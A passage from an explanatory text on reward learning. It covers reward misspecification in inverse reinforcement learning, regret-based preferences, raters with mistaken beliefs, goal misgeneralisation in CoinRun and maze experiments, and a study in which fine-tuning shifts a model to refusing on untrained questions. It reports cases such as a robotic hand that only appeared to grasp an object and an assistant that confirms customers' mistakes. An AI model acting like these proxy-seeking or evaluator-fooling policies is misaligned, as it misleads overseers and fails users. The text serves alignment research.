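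Two features of these examples make them less worrying. First, they require the learner to pick a reward with extreme values when much smaller ones would have fitted equally well. Skalse and Abate's definition covers the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards violates it. They note that the learner may still do well with high probability if the true reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm prefers simple rewards.

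Second, the errors may cancel. If developers fit the traveller's reward with a γ of 0.91 and then train a policy with the same γ in the same environment, the policy will correctly stop at the shop, because the reward was fitted to make stopping better by 1 under those conditions. A wrong model can therefore pass every test of the policy until part of the system changes. For example, if someone later corrects the discount factor without refitting the reward, the policy gets worse.

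Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with many models of behaviour from psychology. Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the reward. They also found that the errors shrank as the model improved, which does not follow from the worst-case theorems alone. Improving the choice model is therefore useful even if it never becomes perfect.

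Skalse and Abate discuss a result about learning the choice model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation always faces degenerate solutions. For example, someone who reliably seeks a reward behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it, and neither explanation is much simpler than the other. The learner therefore needs some assumption about people that does not come from their choices.

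### Which results carry over to comparisons

The definition of robustness and the lemma apply to any kind of data, because f(R) can also be a table of choice probabilities for pairs of segments. The theorems about particular demonstrators do not automatically apply to other kinds of data. The first column of the table below gives Skalse and Abate's results for demonstrations, and the other two give the results of applying the same reasoning to noisy comparisons of segments.

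| Error in the learner's model | Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Comparisons by partial return | Comparisons by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | Changes only the scale | Changes only the scale | Changes only the scale |
| Slightly wrong choice frequencies | Can reverse the reward | Can reverse the reward | Can reverse the reward |
| Wrong discount factor | Can change the optimal policy | The theorems do not apply | Can change the optimal policy |
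| Wrong odds of each next state | Can change the optimal policy | Does not enter the choice model | Can change the optimal policy |
| Wrong noise formula, with the better option still more likely | Optimal policy stays the same | Can change the optimal policy | The order of choices still fixes the optimal policy |

An error in reward scale can do some harm in language models, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty λ for drifting from the starting model.

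The second row also applies to comparisons, because a lead of 0.02 produces a 50.5% majority there too. The theorems on discounting and next-state probabilities depend on data that cannot reveal shaping or redistribution. Noisy comparisons of fragments by partial return reveal both, so the theorems don't apply to them. The theorems do apply to comparisons by regret, for reasons the next part explains.

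In the last row, comparisons by partial return do worse than demonstrations. Suppose a gamble wins 40 points a quarter of the time and loses 10 otherwise, for an average of +2.5, while a safe action gives 0. Raters compare the three outcomes and answer at random 10% of the time. At these stakes they almost never make any other mistake, so they pick the better outcome in 95% of comparisons. If the developers fit the plain logistic formula without accounting for random answers, the best fit assigns about +2.3 to the win and −2.3 to the loss. The gamble then averages −1.2, so R̂ ranks the safe action higher.

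A demonstrator with the same reward and the same habit of answering at random would still gamble more often than not, which is enough to identify the best action. Recovering the size of each reward from comparisons of outcomes requires the error rates, so a mistake in the noise formula distorts the sizes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% random answers, which would avoid this mistake if 10% is correct.

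### What judgements by regret reveal

The regret of a single step is −A*(s, a), where A*(s, a) is the advantage of taking action a in state s and following an optimal policy afterwards. Optimal actions have zero regret, and all others have positive regret.

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret determine the optimal policies. They assume that people compare all possible pairs of segments of some fixed length, prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time, and split evenly when the two are equal. The proof goes as follows:

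1. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward function predicts exactly the same choice probabilities as the true one.
2. The probabilities put all segments in order of regret, so both reward functions produce the same order.
3. The segments at the top have zero regret, which means that they contain only optimal actions.
4. Every optimal action appears in some segment at the top, since one can start with that action and continue optimally.
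5. The top segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state. Both reward functions agree on these segments, so they have the same optimal policies.

The proof does not rely on the exact noise formula, and it holds even if people make no mistakes. It also holds when the discount factor is unknown, because the discount affects which segments count as optimal.

If choices follow the logistic formula with a known β, comparisons by regret reveal more than the optimal policies. Let P be the probability that people prefer a step (s, a) to a step with an optimal action. The optimal step has an advantage of 0, so

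A*(s, a) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

For example, if β is 1 and people prefer waiting to an optimal restart of the router only 12% of the time, waiting has an advantage of about −2. With longer segments, one can fill the remaining steps of both with optimal actions, whose advantage is zero. Comparisons by regret therefore determine the whole advantage function.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the same β provides exactly the same information. Subtracting a constant from all the Q-values in a state does not change the demonstrator's probabilities, so we can write them in terms of advantages. If a* is an optimal action in state s, then

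A*(s, a) = (1/β) log(π(a | s) / π(a* | s)).

If a demonstrator waits 12% of the time and restarts the router 88% of the time, the advantage of waiting is again −2. Conversely, A* determines both the demonstrator's behaviour and the answer to every comparison by regret, so the two kinds of data encode the same function.

Logistic comparisons by regret must therefore leave open the same changes to the reward as Boltzmann-rational behaviour does, which are only potential shaping and successor redistribution. Neither change affects how policies rank in a fixed environment. But when the environment's dynamics change, the learned reward may favour the wrong policies, and Skalse and Abate prove that no data source that leaves redistribution open can rule this out.

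Neither choice model is more informative for every purpose. In the router example, raters who judge purely by regret regard a sensible restart that fails as no worse than one that succeeds, because the decision was the same. They would give the same answers if they preferred a dead connection, provided that restarting had the same average value. Comparisons by partial return do reveal which outcome people want, but they can fail to determine whether an agent should finish its task.

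There is also an intermediate case. Knox and colleagues describe a version of regret that keeps the luck in, and suggest that it may suit people who judge by what happened. It scores a step by

R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s),

so a restart that succeeds beats one that fails. This score is R after potential shaping with V*, with no averaging over next states. Logistic comparisons of this kind would therefore rule out redistribution and leave only shaping open, which does no harm when the dynamics change. Whether raters respond to luck or only to the quality of decisions thus affects how well their reward would transfer.

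### Mistaking advantage for reward

Developers usually assume that raters judge by partial return, whether or not they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. Both choice models put a sum over the steps of a segment into the same logistic formula, but the terms are rewards under partial return and advantages under regret. If developers fit the formula to judgements by regret, they get an estimate of A*. They then treat it as a reward function, R̂, and train a policy to maximise it.

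If the estimate is exact, this does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others have less. When we use these numbers as rewards, no policy can earn more than 0 in total, and a policy that always takes a best action earns 0. Every state is therefore worth 0, and the total for an action equals its reward. The optimal policies are those that take an action with reward 0 at every step, which are the same policies that were optimal under R*.

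For the traveller, V* is 9 at the start and 10 at the shop. Going straight home has an advantage of 8 − 9 = −1, and both steps of the detour have an advantage of 0. With A* as the reward, the returns are −1 and 0 instead of 8 and 9, so stopping at the shop is still better by 1. This holds for every value of γ in the second stage, because later steps on the best route add nothing. Using A* as a reward therefore removes the problem of an unknown discount factor.

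Skalse and Abate's lemma leads to the same conclusion in a different way. We can turn R into A* by adding potential shaping with V* and then averaging over next states. Neither operation changes the ranking of policies, so A* is equivalent to R in the strict sense. People who judge by regret therefore choose as if they judged by partial return with a reward function equivalent to R. The partial return assumption is robust to this error, provided that the comparisons completely determine the fitted function.

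Knox and colleagues also found that agents can learn faster when an estimate of A* replaces the true reward. They tested this in 100 grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, using estimates from 100,000 noiseless comparisons. The agents learned faster because the immediate reward already indicated whether an action was good. But this training is unnecessary, since one could take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

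That shortcut is safe only if people judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the fitted function contains ordinary rewards, and taking the highest one sends the traveller straight home for a reward of 8 instead of to the shop for a reward of 0. Training a policy gives the right result in both cases if the fitted function is exact. If people do judge by regret, this may partly explain why assuming partial return has worked well in practice.

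### A bias for or against stopping

Real data only give an estimate of A*, and the highest estimated advantage in a state is not usually 0. One reason is that comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the constant shift described earlier, so the estimated advantages of the best actions need not be 0.

Suppose an assistant has solved a customer's problem and can either close the case, with an advantage of 0, or ask another unnecessary question, with an advantage of −1. If the fitted function is too high by 2 everywhere, closing the case scores 2 and asking a question scores 1. An assistant that takes the highest-scoring action will close the case. But if training treats the scores as rewards, each question adds 1 to the total reward, and the best policy is to keep asking forever.

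The opposite error makes an agent stop too early. Suppose an agent should keep monitoring a network indefinitely, so continuing has an advantage of 0 and stopping has an advantage of −1. If every score is too low by 2, the agent receives −2 each time it continues and −3 once if it stops, so it gets the highest total by stopping immediately.

Knox and colleagues use this to make a prediction about loops, which are segments that begin and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total under the fitted function, a policy trained on that function will loop forever. If all loops have negative totals, the policy will end the episode. Treating the function as a reward should therefore do worse than choosing the highest score at each step when this bias toward looping or ending conflicts with the task, and at least as well when it suits the task.

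The researchers tested the prediction in 90 small grid worlds, each three or five cells high and one or two wide. The best policy eventually ended the episode in 60 of them and continued forever in the other 30. A simulated rater compared segments of one or two steps by their regret, either without noise or with logistic noise. They fitted the function to 10, 100 or 1,000 of these comparisons, which made 1,080 runs in all, and then compared the two ways of using it.

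The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. They differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal and differed by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This is good evidence that the bias explains the differences, but weaker evidence about how often the bias would matter elsewhere. The grids were tiny, and the researchers arrived at their hypothesis while analysing 90 small grid worlds. If these were the same grids, the result shows only how well the hypothesis fits those cases. The logic is also close to a proof in deterministic tasks with almost no discounting, so a high success rate is unsurprising. We still don't know when the fitting procedure will produce a positive loop, so developers can check for the bias after fitting but can't predict it beforehand.

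Subtracting the highest score in each state sets the best action's score to exactly 0. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 grid worlds, the two methods performed identically. They still advise against it, because the subtraction can change the optimal policies if people actually judge by partial return. With the traveller's ordinary rewards, it would remove the 10 points for going home from the shop, and the detour would no longer be worthwhile.

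They prefer the remedy they had already proposed for the constant shift, which is to add steps with a reward fixed at 0 after the end of an episode. In 30 larger grid worlds, this moved the highest scores closer to 0, and more so with more data, but it did not remove the error completely. They warn that even with this remedy, assuming partial return often introduces an arbitrary bias towards stopping or continuing, and that their results do not justify trusting the assumption blindly.

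### Two readings of language-model training

Developers of language models such as InstructGPT usually treat each answer as a complete task during training, which amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to 0. Knox and colleagues point out that this is an odd choice for an assistant that holds long conversations. If R̂ is a reward, it should be summed over the conversation, and the comparisons give no reason to ignore later turns.

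Using a discount factor of 0 makes more sense if raters judge by regret. Suppose a customer complains of a slow connection. One answer guesses at a fix and another asks which devices are affected. The question doesn't fix the connection by itself, but a rater who considers the later turns may prefer it. The fitted score is then an estimated advantage, which already includes the expected benefit of those turns. Optimizing with a discount factor of 0 means taking the highest-scoring answer at each turn, which is then the right policy for the whole conversation.

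Both readings lead to the same calculations and the same assistant, so we can't tell from the success of these models which reading is correct. Knox and colleagues offer theirs as a more consistent interpretation, not as an experimental finding. Judging by regret is also demanding, because raters must recognise the best available answer and foresee what it would lead to. This is hardest on the difficult questions where developers most need their help.

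Whether the scores are rewards or advantages starts to matter when developers train an assistant over many turns. Adding up the scores is correct if they are rewards, but if they are advantages, it is safe only when the best answer to every prompt scores 0. Comparisons of answers to the same prompt can't guarantee this, because each prompt x may have its own offset f(x).

The loop problem may therefore be worse in conversation than in the grid worlds, where a single constant was enough to cause it. If the best answer to every complaint happens to score +1 and the best answer to every goodbye scores 0, the assistant gets a higher total score by keeping customers dissatisfied. This can happen even if raters judged every answer perfectly, because the error comes from treating their judgements as rewards and adding up scores that were only meaningful within one prompt.

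Knox and colleagues suggest instead fitting an actual reward function with a regret-based choice model. Developers could then use that function when the dynamics change, although redistribution would remain unresolved. The fitting would also be difficult at scale, because each change to the reward function changes the optimal advantages, and the algorithm would need a good approximation of them at every step.

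### Raters who are wrong about what happened

So far, raters have known what the system did, and only the rule for turning rewards into choices was in doubt. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider raters who value the right things but have mistaken beliefs about the behaviour they are judging, as with the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If developers know that the raters believed the hand had grasped the object, they can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to hiding the gap between hand and object from the camera.

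Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works or contains a security flaw. Let λ(ξ, ω) be the degree to which behaviour ξ really has feature ω, and let R(ω) be the value that the rater places on that feature. The true return is

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω), summed over all features.

The rater sees an observation o and believes that each feature is present to the degree ε(o, ω). The rater's score is therefore

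G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω).

If developers know λ, ε and the score of every observation, they can determine the feature values up to any change k(ω) for which Σ ε(o, ω) k(ω) = 0 for every observation o. Such a change does not affect any score, but it changes the true return of ξ by Σ λ(ξ, ω) k(ω). These changes in return are the remaining ambiguity. It disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of combinations that the rater believes in for some observation.

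One of their examples is a vulnerability in code that the evaluator does not notice. Suppose a working program is worth 10 and a vulnerability is worth −30, so a safe program is worth 10 and a vulnerable one −20. If the evaluator never notices the vulnerability, they give both programs a 10. A developer who takes these scores at face value will conclude that the vulnerable program is as good as the safe one.

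A developer who models the rater's beliefs will instead conclude that the value of a vulnerability is unknown, because the scores would be the same whether it was −30 or +30. Modelling the beliefs has turned misspecification into ambiguity. This is progress, because the developer now knows which question to ask, but which program is better still depends on the answer.

Now suppose that the rater also sees a program with an obvious vulnerability, recognises it and gives a score of −20. A program that seems safe scores 10, so a vulnerability is worth −30. The developer can now assign −20 to the program with the hidden vulnerability, even though the rater approved of it. This works as long as the rater recognises vulnerabilities in some programs and the developer knows when the rater misses them.

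If the developer receives comparisons instead of scores, they learn only the differences between scores. Comparing the two programs still gives the value of a vulnerability, but finding the value of a working program requires another comparison, for instance with a program that does nothing.

The result depends heavily on the developer knowing the rater's beliefs accurately. Suppose the rater faintly suspects the hidden vulnerability, with a strength of 0.1, and gives the program a score of 10 − 3 = 7. A developer who knows the strength will correctly calculate the vulnerability's value as −3 / 0.1 = −30. One who estimates the strength at 0.05 will get −60, and one who estimates it at 0.2 will get −15. The fainter the suspicion, the more a small error about its strength distorts the inferred value, much as a small error in choice frequencies can overturn an inferred reward when people choose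 almost evenly.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody will know a rater's features and beliefs exactly. They prove that a different belief model can replace the true one if it meets two conditions. First, it must be able to represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the true model allows, which they call covering. Second, its beliefs must be varied enough to leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, because those features may be rich enough to express human concepts as weighted sums. The proposal is preliminary, and they report no experiments.

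Making one of the two conditions easier to meet also makes the other harder. A longer list of features is more likely to include everything raters care about, which reduces the risk of misspecification. But each additional feature adds another value to determine, so raters have to recognise more kinds of behaviour correctly before the ambiguity disappears.

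## Theory and experiments on what policy training leaves open

Even if nothing goes wrong in the first stage and R̂ equals R*, the policy gap remains, because training scores a policy only on what it does in the training situations.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the agent a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent could miss it and still go to the end of the level.

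The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it if and only if it got the coin. But "get the coin" and "reach the end" required the same behaviour in every training level. In the new levels, the agent's behaviour fitted the second goal, a proxy, better than the first. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the same result. They also found that a little variety in coin placement was enough to prevent it, as an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

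Both papers call failures of this kind goal misgeneralisation. One can define it by behaviour alone, as a policy remaining competent in a new situation but using that competence to bring about something the designers did not intend. An agent that falls into the lava, by contrast, has only failed to generalise its skills. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from training on an objective that does not capture what people want, and notes that a system can have both problems.

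The distinction between skills and goals affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a policy that plans using learned models of its environment and of reward. Better predictions of the environment will usually make such a policy more capable in new situations. If its model of reward is biased, they will also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

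### Whether policies have goals

It is disputed whether a trained policy has a goal at all, in any sense beyond a convenient summary of its behaviour. One reason for doubt is the role that reward plays in training. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, an answer y to a prompt x changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

The second factor is the direction that makes the answer more likely, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction. Nobody computes this expression after training, and the trained policy is just a function from situations to actions. The rule "heater on below 70°F" earns a high reward in the thermostat task, but nothing in the rule represents reward, and a thermostat that follows it will not search for other ways to earn reward. On this view, a trained policy is the result of reward strengthening some behaviours during training,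 and it need not pursue reward at all.

Policies may still have goals of other kinds. Ngo and colleagues argue that a policy may have internally represented goals, meaning either an explicit learned model of reward or learned representations that play a similar role. An agent that represented the end of the level as its destination would have such a goal, even though reaching the end was never itself rewarded.

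The two views can lead to different predictions. If the CoinRun agent has only a habit of moving right, it should go the wrong way in a level where the end is on the left. If it represents the end of the level as a destination, it may turn around. When the end is always on the right, the agent's behaviour fits both explanations, as well as a third, that it is heading for the wall. Inferring a goal from a policy's behaviour is therefore an inverse reinforcement learning problem, with the usual ambiguity that different goals can explain the same behaviour.

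The theory and experiments below require only that a policy behave as if it pursued the proxy goal. The dispute matters more for predicting behavior in untested situations. Attributing a goal to a policy implies that it will find new ways to reach that goal, which is a much stronger claim than saying that it failed in a particular way on a particular set of levels.

### How a proxy goal can pass

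Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn the CoinRun story into a theorem. They consider an environment that comes in many versions, called levels, and a policy that can see which level it is in. There is a true goal R and a proxy goal R̃, both of them reward functions. They sort the levels as follows:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
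- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

The definitions apply in only one direction. They concern whether training penalises policies that follow the proxy, which non-distinguishing levels never do. It doesn't matter if a policy that is optimal for the true goal does badly by the proxy.

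The shift from training to deployment is an increase in the share of levels that are C-distinguishing, from α to β. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Real training does not find the exact optimum, so Theorem 1 assumes only that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy meets this condition in training, is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and falls short of the best true return in deployment by more than β × C.

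The proof constructs such a policy, which follows the proxy goal in every level. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of training, it follows the proxy goal in a way that loses more than C but at most 1, the whole range of returns. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.

If customers are mistaken in 1% of training conversations, the internet assistant that confirms whatever they suspect loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average score can therefore produce this assistant. If 40% of customers are mistaken after release, and confirming a mistake lowers the score by more than 0.5 each time, the assistant's average score will be more than 0.2 below the best.

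The proof also shows that α ≤ ε is stricter than necessary. Only α multiplied by the average loss in distinguishing levels has to stay within the tolerance. If the loss from confirming a mistake were only 0.1, the assistant would still pass with mistaken customers in 20% of training conversations. Small errors can therefore persist despite a good deal of contrary evidence in training.

Theorem 1 shows what can happen, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which of the passing policies training will find, and a policy that serves the true goal also passes. Developers have no direct way to measure ε. The theorem explains why a high training score is weak evidence of how a policy will behave in rare situations, and why more training may help, since it reduces ε. But if α is 0, even perfect optimisation does not determine which of these policies training finds.

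### Training against the worst levels

One response is to stop training on a fixed mixture of levels. The regret of a policy in a level is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that this one gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that solves

min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ],

where Λ is a distribution over levels and G is the policy's average regret under it. One can picture an adversary that looks at the policy and picks the levels where it falls furthest short. The confirming assistant has an average regret of at most 0.01 in the original training conversations. Against the adversary, which supplies only mistaken customers, its regret is more than 0.5.

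Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment. The argument is short:

1. A policy that sees which level it is in can combine the best behaviour for each level, so some policy has zero regret everywhere.
2. The minimax value is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε under the worst distribution.
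3. The deployment distribution cannot be worse than the worst one.

This argument does not use the proxy goal, so developers need not know what it is. They do need to be able to train in distinguishing levels and have a reliable reward there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies within ε of the minimax optimum stay within ε of the best return under every possible distribution. If the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens by the size of the adversary's error.

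The guarantee can weaken much more when the policy cannot observe everything about its level. Suppose two faults look identical to the assistant but need opposite repairs, and the right repair earns 1 while the wrong one earns 0. The assistant can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5. No policy can have a lower worst-case regret, so a policy with a regret of 0.5 on mistaken customers also counts as minimax optimal. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the criterion so that it continues to reduce regret where that is still possible.

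Regret is also limited as a measure of safety because it compares a policy with the best one. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that results of this kind cannot distinguish a merely suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. For example, suppose returns range from −1,000 to 10, and having no assistant is worth 0. A policy whose regret is within 2% of that range, or about 20 points, could be worth −10, which is worse than having no assistant.

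In maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training on the levels where the policy's return was lowest produced policies that failed even in ordinary levels. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels that the adversary kept were mazes with no route to the goal. Every policy gets a return of 0 in such a maze, so the policy can't learn anything from it. An adversary that maximises regret would not favour these mazes, because the regret in them is also 0.

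### Experiments in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three tasks in which a simulated mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. Then they tested each trained policy in distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly how common these levels had to be before ordinary training on a fixed mixture gave the intended behaviour.

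| Task | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner, where the cheese usually is | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish, where the cheese usually is | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys as well as chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the mice still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, their behaviour earned a low return under the true goal but a high return under the proxy goal, which supports calling the failure goal misgeneralisation rather than incompetence. The evidence is less clear for Keys and Chests, where the proxy goal is hard to define, so the researchers instead counted the keys a mouse carried.

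The thresholds do not transfer from one task to another. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels, but 2% was not enough in two of the three mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing methods to approximate the adversary in minimax regret. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the ordinary mixture, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could create more distinguishing levels from existing ones, but not from non-distinguishing levels.

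Both methods usually raised the share of distinguishing levels in training, and in every task regret-based training worked at some shares where ordinary training failed. With the cheese in the corner, all versions succeeded at a share of 1%. The strongest version, which combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, succeeded in all three tasks even at a share of 1 in 100,000.

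That version depends on solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which developers can't do for most real tasks. The practical alternative estimates the best possible return in a level as the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. This estimate worked poorly in Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance. Its best past attempt may be nearly as poor as its present one, which makes the estimated regret close to 0 and the level look unimportant. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training, apparently because a more flexible adversary can shift training further toward the levels that a bad estimate favors.

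The weaker versions also failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough, and none of the main methods could find such levels if the mixture contained none. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even if the mixture started with no distinguishing levels. So a person or procedure must be able to generate these levels. Maps of performance by cheese position also showed policies that handled most positions but failed at a few.

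Longer training only partly substituted for regret-based methods. In the cheese-on-a-dish task, ordinary training succeeded with a share of 1 in 1,000 after more than 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

When two goals fit the training levels almost equally well, the way the policy receives its information can determine which one it learns, a factor that Theorem 1 leaves out. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids. In the main experiments, six grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, a setup the researchers chose to get a clear case of misgeneralisation. In another experiment they used one grid for each, and all methods were fairly robust even at small shares. The extra dish grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce a mouse that went for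 the dish, although they did not change what earned reward.

*CoinRun* (2023) tests a different approach for cases where developers can reach new levels but cannot score behaviour in them. Its agent trained on the usual levels, where the coin is at the end, then kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information. The paper reports that the agent generalised correctly. This is encouraging, but the agent still had access to levels that separate the coin from the end of the level, and a moved coin is an unusually easy change to notice.

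### Choosing between ready-made policies

The mice learned from scratch, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with many behaviours already available. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose available behaviours they knew exactly. They took multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a standard benchmark, and made two sets that differed only in their label, A or B.

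They then defined two policies. "Alice" answers correctly on set A and refuses on set B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Each states its name before responding. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to imitate 1,500 transcripts, half from each policy. The fine-tuned model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise, whichever label it was given.

Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on set A alone, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on set A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on set B. Training on set B instead had the opposite effect.

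The model still had the knowledge when its accuracy fell to 0, because it was answering the same questions correctly under the other label. Its accuracy on set A also ended close to the 65% that the original model had scored before this training. Barzdukas and colleagues explain that accuracy did not simply double with Alice's share because they measured it by always taking the model's most probable output, which magnifies small imbalances between the two names. In preliminary runs that sampled outputs in proportion to their probability, doubling Alice's share raised accuracy from 0.30 to 0.60.

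Their mathematical account treats the model as a mixture, in which policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. The weights come from adjustable numbers ηᵢ through

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ).

The policies themselves stay fixed. If training increases the average reward r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ by following its gradient, then each number changes at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

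Suppose Alice is right 64% of the time on set A and Bob always refuses. With equal weights, r̄ is 0.32, so Alice's weight rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.64 − 0.32) = 0.16 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero. Behaviour on set B does not appear in the equation, so it does not affect which policy wins.

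They also prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy does worse, the tied policy with the larger initial weight gains weight relative to the other. To see why, let vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), so that weights are proportional to 1/vᵢ. For the tied policies, the difference between the two v's stays constant while both shrink. If the v's start at 1 and 2, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. When the first v has fallen to 0.1, the second is at 1.1, and the weights are in the ratio 11 to 1.

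This bears on the internet assistant, where working out the cause and confirming the customer's suspicion are tied policies if no customer in training is mistaken. As training eliminates policies that do worse than these two, it also amplifies any initial advantage one of them had over the other. But this depends on the training method. Under natural gradient ascent, a variant that measures steps by how much they change the probabilities, the ratio between the tied policies' probabilities stays the same. The proof also doesn't show whether one of the tied policies eventually takes over completely.

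The basic result held under several changes. For three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, accuracy also fell to zero on the set they did not train on. In another version, the researchers dropped the labels and used questions from two different benchmarks. Training on one benchmark raised accuracy on it from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on the other fell from 37% to 0%. When the policies no longer gave names and instead differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, training on set B raised accuracy on that set from 38% to 87% and cut accuracy on set A from 55% to 11%.

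A further experiment imitated developers who keep retraining a model on recent tasks. It labelled questions with the years 2024 to 2027 and mixed three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions made the second policy dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the third dominant. Each round improved accuracy on questions from the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions remained zero.

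These failures were largely built into the mixtures. No policy in the first answers both sets, and none in the last answers questions from 2027, so training had no well-generalising policy to select. If the first mixture had included one, it would have tied with Alice on set A, and by the result on ties, its success would have depended on its starting weight. In the mathematics, training only reweights policies, but in a real network it can also alter them. A model that refuses to answer isn't obviously pursuing another goal, so the experiment shows a policy gap but not necessarily goal misgeneralisation.

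Barzdukas and colleagues present the work as an existence proof and don't claim that natural failures look like this. Its relevance depends on whether ordinary language models contain policies that agree on the training tasks but differ elsewhere, and on whether reinforcement learning mostly selects among them. On the second point, they cite work by Yue and colleagues (2025) suggesting that reinforcement learning may mainly strengthen reasoning abilities a model already has.

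### Compared with the inverse reinforcement learning observer

Policy training and the inverse reinforcement learning observer have opposite tasks, but each has to pick one candidate from the many that fit.

| | Observer | Policy training with a correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What a person chooses | The reward for what the policy does in training |
| Candidates that fit | Rewards that would produce the same choices | Policies that earn the same, or nearly the same, reward |
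| Still open with unlimited data | Potential shaping and successor redistribution, under the usual models of noisy choice | Behaviour in situations that never occur in training |
| Harmless if | All the rewards that fit favour the same policy | All the policies that fit do equally well in deployment |
| What narrows the choice | Behaviour in a changed environment | Training in distinguishing situations |

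When the share of distinguishing levels is exactly zero, the remaining ambiguity resembles ambiguity in the reward, because more training of the same kind cannot remove it. When the share is small but positive, the problem is more like a shortage of data. The evidence exists but has too little weight to affect the outcome until training becomes more exact or someone makes the distinguishing levels more common.

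Developers can do more about this than the observer can. The observer has no independent access to the reward, so when two candidate rewards fit the same choices, nothing else in the data shows which is right. In policy training, developers have the correct reward, R̂, by assumption. Once they find a conversation in which the two assistants answer differently, they can use R̂ to tell which answer is better and train on more conversations like it. They still have to find such a conversation among all those that might occur after release.

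## How the two stages' ambiguities combine

Developers can use R̂ to judge an unusual conversation only if R̂ is right about conversations of that kind. If R̂ was learned from comparisons, it may be wrong about them. More than one reward function can fit the comparisons, and the choice among them then affects which policies can pass training.

### The set of possible outcomes

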